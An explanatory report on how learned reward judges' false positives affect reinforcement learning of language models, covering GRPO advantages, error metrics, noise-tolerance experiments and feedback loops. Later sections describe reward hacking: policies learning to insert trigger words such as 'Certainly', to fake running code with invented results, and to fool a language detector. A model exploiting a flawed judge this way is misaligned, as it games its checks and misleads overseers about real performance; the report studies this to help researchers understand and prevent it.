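# How false positives in learned reward judges affect reinforcement learning

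## What is a learned judge, and what are its false positives?

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, using scores. The policy produces an output, which receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a language model, a typical output is a worked solution to a maths problem, a short program or an essay.

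A judge is a learned model whose verdict on another model's output serves as the reward. Papers also call it a verifier, a reward model or a critic. For some tasks, a simple program can supply the reward instead, by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running code against unit tests, which check its results on known inputs. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use judges because many tasks have no such check, and even in maths a program often fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected notation.

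A false positive is a bad output that the judge accepts. During training, the judge rewards the policy for that output, so the policy can learn to produce more like it.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps. In a simple example from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs.

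The policy samples several outputs for each prompt, and the judge scores each one. Plesner and colleagues sampled 16 programs per problem and normally ran three unit tests on each program. In two of their runs, a language model replaced the test runner. This judge read the program and each test and predicted whether the test would pass, without running anything. The predictions together determined the program's reward. The researchers still ran the real tests, but only to measure how often the judge was right. The score from a trusted check like this is called the oracle reward. It measures true performance or comes close to it, since a program can pass three tests and still fail on another input.

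In the third step the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. An advantage states how much better an output scored than some baseline, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Most of the recent work on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the baseline is the average score of the other attempts at the same prompt together with the output itself:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

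Here r_i is the reward of output i, and the group is the set of outputs for one prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Finally, the algorithm updates the policy. It applies each output's advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in that output, raising the tokens' probability if the advantage is positive and lowering it if negative. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting far from the model it started as. The loop then repeats with the updated policy.

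If a group of eight outputs contains two good ones and the judge scores them all correctly, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each good output then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each bad one about −0.58. If the judge also accepts two of the bad outputs, the mean and standard deviation both become 0.5, so the four accepted outputs each get +1 and the four rejected ones −1. Training now reinforces the two false positives instead of mildly discouraging them, and the advantage of each good output falls by about 40%.

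If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that such groups are common even under a correct judge. It also draws a more worrying consequence from an idealised analysis of GRPO. The analysis shows that GRPO raises the policy's success rate above the starting model's, but it counts any rewarded response as a success, so the result also applies to false positives.

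### A judge is not a value function

The word "critic" causes some confusion here because in much of reinforcement learning it refers to a value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward the policy can expect. The value function usually provides the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), GRPO's predecessor, trains one alongside the policy, while GRPO uses the group mean instead.

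The distinction between a judge and a value function used as a baseline matters because their errors have different effects. If the value function overrates a prompt, the algorithm subtracts too much from the reward of every output to that prompt. This makes the updates noisier, but in the simplest case it doesn't change their average direction, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output cancels out in expectation. Practical versions of PPO use the value function in more elaborate ways, and there its errors can also bias the update. When a judge overrates one output, it changes which outputs score higher than others, and a better baseline won't correct that. This report counts a value function as a judge only where its output is itself the reward.

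### How to measure a judge's errors

For a judge that either accepts or rejects, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is good | true positive | false negative |
| Output is bad | false positive | true negative |

The designer must decide what counts as "good" before a judge's false positives can be measured. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths solution that reaches the right answer by faulty steps. Accepting it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants right answers.

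Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Subtracting one from the other gives J, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for a judge that accepts bad outputs more often than good ones. When a judge's mistakes are random, they multiply the training signal by J.

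Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good. Unlike recall and FPR, it depends on what the policy produces as well as on the judge. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of the policy's outputs that are good. Accepted good outputs then make up TPR·p of everything the policy writes, and accepted bad ones make up FPR·(1−p), so

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1−p))

Take a judge with recall 0.95 and FPR 0.30, and give it 1,000 outputs at each of three base rates.

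| Base rate | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 270 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 475 | 150 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 760 | 60 | 0.93 |

Every row describes the same judge, with J at 0.65. On hard tasks, where the policy rarely succeeds, about three in four of the judge's rewards go to bad outputs, compared with about one in fourteen on easy tasks. To reach a precision of 0.76 on the hard tasks, the judge would need an FPR of roughly 3%, a ninth of its actual rate.

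GRPO makes the hard case worse than the precision figure suggests. At a base rate of 0.1, about 43% of groups of eight contain no good output, if the outputs are independent. A perfect judge would reject all eight, and the group would not change the policy. If a judge wrongly accepts one of them, that output gets an advantage of about +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with accept-or-reject rewards.

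The table also makes the judge look better than it is, because it holds recall and FPR fixed while the tasks get harder. Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose language models are about 20 points less accurate as judges on hard items.

Precision is therefore a poor measure for comparing judges across papers, or even across two runs in the same paper. Plesner and colleagues' two judges both had recall above 90%, and the smaller one had lower precision, but each judge scored the outputs of the policy it was training. A policy that writes worse programs lowers its judge's precision even if the judge is no worse. Plesner and colleagues conclude that, without testing both judges on the same outputs, they cannot use the curves to separate the quality of the judge from the quality of the policy.

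### Rules reject too much, judges accept too much

Answer-matching programs tend to reject correct answers, while learned judges tend to accept wrong ones. A matching program checks whether the final answer equals the key. Wrong answers rarely do, so false positives are few, but the program also rejects correct answers written in any of the many forms the programmer did not foresee. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers have a precision of 0.99 or higher on maths, with average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, where answers vary more in wording, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of one checker configuration on answers within its intended scope.

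A learned judge can, at least in principle, handle unusual notation better than a checker that requires an exact match. But a wrong solution from a competent policy shares most of its features with a correct one, including the layout, the vocabulary and the confident last line. This similarity is probably a large part of why judges accept wrong solutions too often, though the evidence that they do so is stronger than the evidence for any one cause. Judges also respond to superficial cues such as a stock opening phrase.

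The most quoted comparison of a model judge with a rule checker uses MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. Gupta and Joshi give the figures, which come from an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The answers were written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model. Of the 500 answers, the model judge wrongly accepted 168 (33.6% false positives) and wrongly rejected 81 (16.2% false negatives). The rule checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 52 (10.4% false negatives).

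The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, which Cai and colleagues label as marginal rates. Gupta and Joshi repeat them without the label, in a survey that elsewhere defines the false-positive rate as a share of the bad outputs. By that definition, the judge's rate must be higher. The judge wrongly rejected 81 good answers, so at most 419 of the 500 were bad, and its FPR was at least 40%. By the same reasoning, its recall was at most 76%. Whatever the true split between good and bad answers, these counts cannot give a J above about 0.04, which means the judge hardly told good answers from bad ones.

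So the figure is good evidence that a judge can lean heavily towards acceptance. It is poor evidence of how far a typical judge does, because it covers one model's answers to one benchmark and Cai and colleagues do not name the judge in the appendix. Other judges look much better, though they still lean towards acceptance. On medical rubrics (lists of criteria that an answer should meet), Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. On science rubrics, the same comparison gave 19.8% and 4.4%.

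Cai and colleagues give an example of a false positive and a false negative. The first problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ⋯ + 99 − 100, which is −50. The policy miscopied the sum and then repeatedly printed an empty answer box, but the judge gave it full marks. The second problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, when each has a one-in-five chance. The policy answered 0.028672, which equals the answer key's 448/15625, but the rule checker rejected it for not being a fraction. According to the raw record, the judge rejected it too, so a learned judge does not always accept correct answers that a rule checker rejects.

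Learned judges can also be too strict, and rules too lenient. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of bad answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, as a strict rule might. Unit tests are rules that can accept too much, because they check a program on only a handful of inputs. The original tests of MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, pass 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejects, although on inspection only about half of those programs are wrong. One maths checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a model. It is still a reasonable first guess that answer-matching rules err by rejecting correct answers and that language models giving a verdict in words err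 by accepting wrong ones, but this doesn't replace measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs.

Those rates can also change during training, either because the judge changes and gives the same output a different verdict (judge change), or because the policy starts to produce different outputs while the judge stays fixed (policy shift). Telling them apart takes some work, because both can produce the same rise in the measured false-positive rate.

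## What do random false positives do to the training signal?

A judge's errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is good. Such a judge accepts a good output with probability equal to its recall (TPR) and a bad output with probability equal to its false-positive rate (FPR). Real judges are rarely this simple, but theorists can solve the random case almost completely, which makes it a useful baseline for comparison with more harmful errors.

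### Why the signal shrinks by J

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let r be the judge's reward. On average a good output earns TPR and a bad one earns FPR. A single line covers both cases:

E[r | r*] = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·r* = FPR + J·r*

Cai and colleagues prove this by assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt and output, and that its mistakes are independent of the randomness in sampling the outputs. They acknowledge that real judges can break these assumptions, for instance when a particular phrase makes a false positive more likely.

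GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share p of the outputs is good, that average is FPR + J·p in expectation, and the subtraction leaves

J·(r* − p)

A perfect judge would leave the clean signal, r* − p. The constant FPR cancels, so an imperfect judge leaves that signal multiplied by J. For a judge with recall 0.95 and FPR 0.30, that is 65% of the clean signal, in the same direction. Subtracting the judge's FPR from every reward therefore doesn't help, because, as Cai and colleagues point out, GRPO's centring and scaling undo any such adjustment before it reaches the update. Their own gradient corrections act after that step.

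The factor is exactly J only if the algorithm stops at subtracting the mean, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which false positives change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the result for large groups. The average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by

J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = FPR + J·p

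Here q is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts. For a perfect judge, q equals p and J equals 1. The table applies the formula to the judge with recall 0.95 and FPR 0.30.

| Base rate p | Gap with clean rewards | Gap with this judge | Share of the signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 1.69 | 68% |

The share stays close to J on easy and medium tasks but falls well below it on hard ones. With clean rewards, a group with one rare success has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it amplifies the signal from that success. False positives add other accepted outputs to the group, which raises the standard deviation and removes most of that amplification. The last column is also the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, so one can estimate the loss from a labelled sample of the policy's outputs.

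### Two groups of eight

Averages don't show how much a single update rewards wrong answers. In the earlier group of eight, the judge accepted two wrong answers along with the two correct ones, so half of the positive weight went to wrong answers. In any group with accept-or-reject rewards, every accepted output gets the same advantage, so the share of positive weight on wrong answers is one minus the judge's precision in that group.

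A policy can still learn when half the positive weight in its updates goes to wrong answers, because the other wrong answers get negative weight. Of the six wrong answers, two get +1 and four get −1, an average of −0.33, while the correct answers average +1. The gap between correct and wrong answers has shrunk from 2.31 to 1.33, but it still favours the correct ones. A judge with random false positives can therefore have poor precision and still have a positive J.

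A group with no correct answer should produce no update, but one false positive produces a large one, with +2.65 for the accepted answer and −0.38 for each of the other seven.

Suppose one of those eight answers opens with "Certainly". If the error is random, the judge picks that answer one time in eight and a different answer the other seven times. The "Certainly" answer gets +2.65 when it is picked and −0.38 when it isn't, so its average is exactly zero. Over many groups, the error doesn't push the policy to open with "Certainly" more or less often. If the judge instead accepts the answer because of its opening word, the answer gets +2.65 every time, with no negative values to offset it.

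The difference between random and consistent false positives grows with training. Random ones add noise to learning because they push the policy in independent directions, and these pushes partly cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of their number, so after 100 such groups, they have moved the policy about as far as 10 pushes of the same size in one direction would. Consistent false positives push in the same direction each time, so they have moved it the full 100.

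Many judges are deterministic and give the same text the same wrong verdict every time. Their errors can still average out like random ones when they depend on quirks of wording that the policy doesn't repeat across outputs. When bad outputs share a feature that triggers the error, the errors no longer average out, and the policy may learn to produce that feature.

### Does noise change the speed or the destination?

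Rad and colleagues ask whether random errors only slow training or also change its outcome. They model each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, in which each arm is a recurring way of answering, such as a standard solution method or a common mistake. The policy assigns a probability to each arm, and GRPO shifts probability towards arms with above-average rewards.

They replace the random updates with their average, a simplification that physicists call a mean-field analysis. In the simplest case, with one good arm and one bad one, the share p of good outputs then changes at the rate

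dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because a comparison needs both good and bad outputs in the sample. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's underlying scores change. With several arms of each kind, an extra positive factor changes the speed but not the direction.

Everything except J in this equation is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

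- If J is above zero, p rises towards 1 and the policy learns.
- If J is zero, there is no average movement, and only the chance of sampling pushes the policy around.
- If J is below zero, p falls towards 0 and training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

If J is above zero, training with a noisy judge reaches the same result as training with a perfect one, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. Because the noisy judge's errors don't favour any particular mistake, the remaining bad outputs also spread across the bad arms instead of concentrating on one.

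The result assumes that verdicts are accept or reject, that the error rates are the same for every arm, and that the policy takes small steps on fresh samples. The policy must also produce some good outputs at the start, because an arm with zero probability is never sampled. The model treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out any effect of one prompt's updates on another. If the error rates drift during training, the equation gives only the direction of change at each moment.

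Even within these assumptions, "twice as many steps" is a simplification. Late in training with clean rewards, the share of bad outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. It still does so if the judge makes only false positive errors, because few bad outputs remain for it to accept. With false negatives, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which is much slower, because the judge keeps rejecting some of the many good outputs. By this account, false negatives slow training more than false positives do once the policy is nearly perfect.

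Random false positives do change where training ends up if the algorithm penalises drift from the starting model, usually with a KL penalty. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If J is positive, that point lies between the starting model and a perfect policy. A noisier judge weakens the effect of the reward, so the balance point moves back towards the starting model. With a strong penalty, the improvement over the starting model is roughly proportional to J/σ at the starting base rate. More training won't recover the lost improvement, because the policy has already stopped changing.

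### The code experiments

Rad and colleagues test these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They run the unit tests for each program, then randomly flip each verdict independently at chosen rates. They use groups of eight programs, no KL penalty, and five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solves about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

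| J | FPR | Recall | Validation accuracy | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The signs match the predictions. The evidence is weaker for "rate, not fate", the claim that noise slows learning without changing the final result. After two passes through the data, the noisy runs were still behind the clean one. Nobody knows whether they would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues take no position. In either case, a developer with a fixed budget gets a worse model.

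The collapse at J = −0.1 is also far larger than the theory suggests. At the starting accuracy, that judge should push the policy down less than a tenth as hard as clean rewards push it up, yet accuracy fell by more than the clean run gained. Rad and colleagues suspect the length limit is responsible. As the policy gets worse, it may write longer outputs. The software gives zero reward to outputs cut off at the limit, and the resulting false negatives would lower J further. If so, the errors in that run were no longer purely random.

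In the two rows with a J of 0.3, the policy trained with a judge that made only false positives solved 14.6% of problems, and the one trained with a judge that made only false negatives solved 16.0%. Rad and colleagues explain the difference by the late-training rates, but those rates imply the opposite result, since false positives alone keep the faster 1/t² pattern. The rates also don't apply to a policy that solves only one problem in seven, because it is not late in training.

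Their formula for the advantage gap does better. At a base rate of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 for the judge with only false negatives and 0.68 for the judge with only false positives. Those values assume large groups. For groups of eight, they are 0.75 and 0.60, a much smaller difference, because the judge with only false negatives rejects all eight programs in 73% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. The ordering would reverse for a policy that solves more than half of its problems. So false positives seem to do more harm on hard tasks because they obscure the rare success, as in the earlier table.

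Noise in the individual updates probably also matters. At the starting accuracy, every program the strict judge accepts is correct, while 83% of those the lenient judge accepts are wrong. The lenient judge's updates would therefore vary more, even if the two judges' average signals were equal.

The difference is only 1.4 percentage points, about eight validation problems, and the results table doesn't include the spread across runs. Rad and colleagues advise that "False positives are especially dangerous", and Gupta and Joshi cite this comparison in their survey when they repeat that false positives do more harm at equal J. That is a sensible guess for a policy that usually fails, and it has some theory behind it, but one pair of settings on one small model can't establish it as a general rule.

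### Why it matters which verdicts flip together

In Rad and colleagues' experiments, each program's verdict flips independently. Plesner and colleagues compare four ways to distribute errors on MBPP's Python problems (374 for training and 90 for validation). Each problem has a grid of 48 pass-or-fail results, with a row for each of 16 programs and a column for each of three tests. Depending on the method, they flip whole grids, columns, rows or single cells with a chosen probability. They draw new errors each time a problem comes up.

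At a flip rate of 10%, all four have a J of 0.8 for each test result. The scores below are the best average share of tests passed on the validation problems, with a deduction for answers that contain no code. The number of runs is in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All results in the group | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
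| One test, for every program | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All tests of one program | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| Each result separately | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Errors shared by the whole group lower performance by at most about 1.5 points, while errors that differ between programs lower it by 3 to 5. The exact sizes are uncertain because most cells have only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models, and there is an algebraic reason to expect it.

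When every result in a group flips, each reward r becomes 1 − r. The order of the programs reverses, the standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage changes sign. In the group of eight with two correct answers, the correct ones would get −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. With a flip probability of f, the expected advantage is therefore

(1 − f)·A + f·(−A) = (1 − 2f)·A

Since both error rates equal f, J equals 1 − 2f. When all the labels in a group flip together, the expected signal is multiplied by exactly this factor, even after division by the standard deviation, and its direction stays right as long as f is below one half. A flip rate of 10% therefore always leaves 80% of the signal. When each program's label flips separately, false positives raise the standard deviation on hard problems, and the same flip rate leaves only 62% in large groups with a base rate of 0.1. Separate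 flips also change the order within a group, so some wrong programs score higher than some correct ones.

Plesner and colleagues then raise the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs at each rate. They score each run by averaging two late evaluations instead of picking its best one. Training without flips scores 0.890. The average score drops by less than 1 percentage point at flip rates up to 20%, then by 2.0 points at 30%, 8.4 at 40% and 53.5 at 50%. A smaller test on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, showed no visible drop at 30%.

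With 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 5% noise, it runs from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 2.7. These intervals cover only variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so a new set of problems would add uncertainty. The results make a large loss from this kind of noise unlikely on this task, but they do not show that 20% noise is harmless.

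Plesner and colleagues did not add noise to the −0.25 penalty for programs without a proper code block. At a flip rate of 50%, J is zero and the test results provide no training signal on average, yet the best scores still averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. The policy could still learn from the penalty to finish its answer and present it as code. Early outputs often ran out of space before doing so, so some of the improvement at every noise level may come from formatting.

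### Why the asymmetric sweep cannot rank the two errors

Plesner and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, which looks like the experiment needed to decide which error is worse. They explain why it can't. For each group they made two random decisions, one that turns all failures into passes and one that turns all passes into failures. With a false-negative rate of a and a false-positive rate of b, there are three possible results when all the programs contain code:

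- Neither decision applies, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the advantages are correct.
- Both apply, with probability ab, and every advantage changes sign.
- Exactly one applies, with probability a + b − 2ab. All programs then get the same reward and there is no update.

Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities. GRPO uses only reward differences within a group, so a judge provides no training signal if it accepts every program in the group or rejects every one. The formatting penalty has no meaningful effect on this symmetry.

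The sweep does show that single runs on this benchmark can differ by two points or more by chance. Swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates leaves the noise practically unchanged, so any difference between the two scores is due to chance. With a false-positive rate of 0.50 and a false-negative rate of 0.15, the best score was 0.886, and with the rates swapped it was 0.860. With rates of 0.50 and 0.05, the run with more false negatives did better, by 1.8 points. Ranking the two errors requires separate draws for each output, as in Rad and colleagues' experiments, and more runs than anyone has yet reported.

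### How much noise can training tolerate?

Other studies, whose main results Gupta and Joshi collect, disagree sharply about how much random reward errors harm training. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and training still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), found that independent random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

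How the errors are grouped may explain part of this. Lv and colleagues flipped all the verdicts for a question together, as Plesner and colleagues did in their main sweep, so each group of answers either kept its order or had it reversed. This is the mildest arrangement. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each verdict separately. A claim that training tolerates 40% noise is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of flipping was used.

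The training set-up matters too. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and without clipping. With a fixed budget, slower learning means a lower final score. The KL penalty lowers the point at which learning stops. Gupta and Joshi use this to reconcile the losses with Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts full recovery only without a penalty. Plesner and colleagues used no KL penalty.

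When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a test, the noisy run improved by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts no such effect, but it assumes steps too small to trigger clipping. Plesner and colleagues show that with larger steps, if whole groups flip half the time, the average objective is flat inside the clipping range and its gradient outside the range leads back in. Clipping can therefore restrain a policy that random updates have pushed too far. This is consistent with the 6-point improvement, but the test was short and doesn't isolate the cause.

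Models also differ in ways that J does not capture. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only slow learning. In Plesner and colleagues' runs on MBPP, the same model fell from a best score of 0.658 to a final score of 0.505 even with clean rewards. A model that is unstable without noise is poor evidence of what noise does, and it probably tolerates less noise.

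In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that carried no information about correctness (J = 0), and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers have proposed clipping effects, earlier exposure to the test problems and the model's general strength as explanations, but have not settled on one. The gains mostly vanished on a newer competition set, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers who test noise tolerance with this Qwen model on MATH-500 may therefore see gains that don't depend on correct rewards and mistake them for robustness. The problem could be widespread, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. It is less of a worry for Rad and colleagues' code experiments, where the run at J = 0 gained only 0.6 points.

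Some of the disagreement is about errors that aren't random. Zhu and Kang argue in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that noise does serious harm. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A wrong reference rewards the same mistake every time its question comes up, so these errors don't average out as random errors do, although the policy also can't exploit them to earn rewards on other questions.

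## When does the policy learn to produce false positives?

If a judge accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, it rewards that phrase on every question, so the policy can learn to write it. A wrong reference answer, by contrast, rewards only one mistake on one question. When errors depend on a feature of the output, the judge's average error rate no longer predicts the result of training, because the average depends on how often the policy uses the feature, and training changes that.

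### The feedback loop

Suppose a judge accepts every good output, and accepts a bad one only if it contains a particular phrase. Its FPR is the share of bad outputs that contain the phrase. If that share starts at 2%, J is 0.98 and the judge looks excellent.

Sooner or later the policy samples a bad output containing the phrase, and the judge accepts it. Under GRPO, an accepted output never gets a negative advantage, and it gets a positive one whenever the judge rejects another output in the group. The update therefore makes the phrase more likely, and the judge rewards it more often in the next batch. If the phrase eventually appears in 90% of bad outputs, the FPR is 90% and J is 0.10. The rise in FPR comes entirely from policy shift, because the judge still gives every text the same verdict as at the start.

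J stays above zero throughout, so Rad and colleagues' rule for random errors predicts that training will succeed. But that rule applies only when error rates are uniform. Here the FPR is 100% for bad outputs with the phrase and zero for those without it, so the average FPR doesn't describe either group.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows the loop in a very simple setting, using search procedures that choose among answer templates in place of a language model. One procedure, trained on a deliberately faulty maths checker, ended with an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of its answers.

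Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the loop takes hold. They assume a fixed judge that accepts every good output, and they replace the noisy updates with their exact average. Let h be the share of accepted outputs that are false positives, which is one minus precision. They show that h grows whenever this sum is positive:

(s_F − s_G)·(s_G − s_R) + h·‖s_F − s_G‖²

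Each s is a direction in the policy's parameter space. Moving along s_F makes false positives more likely, s_G does the same for good outputs, and s_R for rejected ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with h if the directions stay the same. The feedback loop arises because false positives account for more of the update as they account for more of the reward.

The first term measures a side effect of learning the task. It is positive if the change that favours good outputs over rejected ones also favours false positives over good outputs. If learning the task moves the policy away from false positives, the term is negative and can stop the loop.

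The policy can improve even while h rises. If the judge accepts a share a of all outputs, the share of good outputs is a(1 − h). True performance falls only when h rises fast enough to outweigh the growth in a. The average reward equals a, so it rises whether true performance improves or falls. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor with access to only the judge's verdicts and the policy's own data can determine whether the accepted outputs include any false positives.

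### Adding errors to a correct checker

The most direct evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They started with a checker that was always right and added one kind of error at a time, so they knew the oracle reward at every step. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. At each step, the model answered 64 new problems four times each.

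They sort the results into four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker's error rates stay near zero. It is delayed if true performance lags behind the ideal run but ends close to it. It plateaus if performance rises but settles clearly below the ideal run, and it collapses if performance eventually falls, usually to almost nothing.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

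| Error added to the checker | Outcome | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ideal | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | delay | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | delay | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
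| Accepts answers less than 10% off | plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | plateau | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

OLMo's run with 50% random false negatives ended 13.5 points below the ideal run, so "delay" understates the harm. At the same J, OLMo did better with random false positives than with random false negatives, while Qwen did slightly worse. This experiment therefore does not support a general rule that random false positives do more harm.

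The plateaus are worse than they first appear, at least for Qwen, because the untrained model already scored 53.3% when it sampled its answers less randomly. After training with a checker that accepted "Certainly", it scored only 11 points higher than that.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage, even when they were extreme. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. A policy can avoid false negatives by dropping the feature that causes them, but it still has to answer correctly to earn the reward.

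False positives remove that requirement. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. By then nearly every answer in a group earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The policy kept the ability it had already gained, because aiming for a nearly right answer doesn't conflict with aiming for the right one.

The general pattern held when Egashira and colleagues changed the training algorithm, repeated the main runs with three random seeds and trained a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo for 250 steps. But the outcome depended on the starting model as well as on the judge. When they started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rewarding near misses caused collapse at every tolerance except 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did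 not push it to improve.

### Why one word stops learning and another destroys it

The two trigger words have the same rule but produced very different results. In both runs the checker accepted every correct answer, so J never fell below zero, even during the collapse.

The difference comes from the behaviour that accompanied each word. With "Certainly", the policy began with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. Early in training, most ordinary attempts failed and got negative advantages, while the code-like answers never did. Training therefore discouraged step-by-step arithmetic and encouraged pretending to run a program.

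Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A* over all outputs that contain t

Here A* is the advantage an output would get from a perfect judge. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct answers would each have an advantage of +1.73 under a perfect judge, and the six wrong ones −0.58. A phrase that appears in both correct answers and two wrong ones therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears in four wrong answers and no correct ones has −0.58.

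To test the idea, they looked for three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo model used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. In each run, the checker accepted any answer containing that model's phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
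|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

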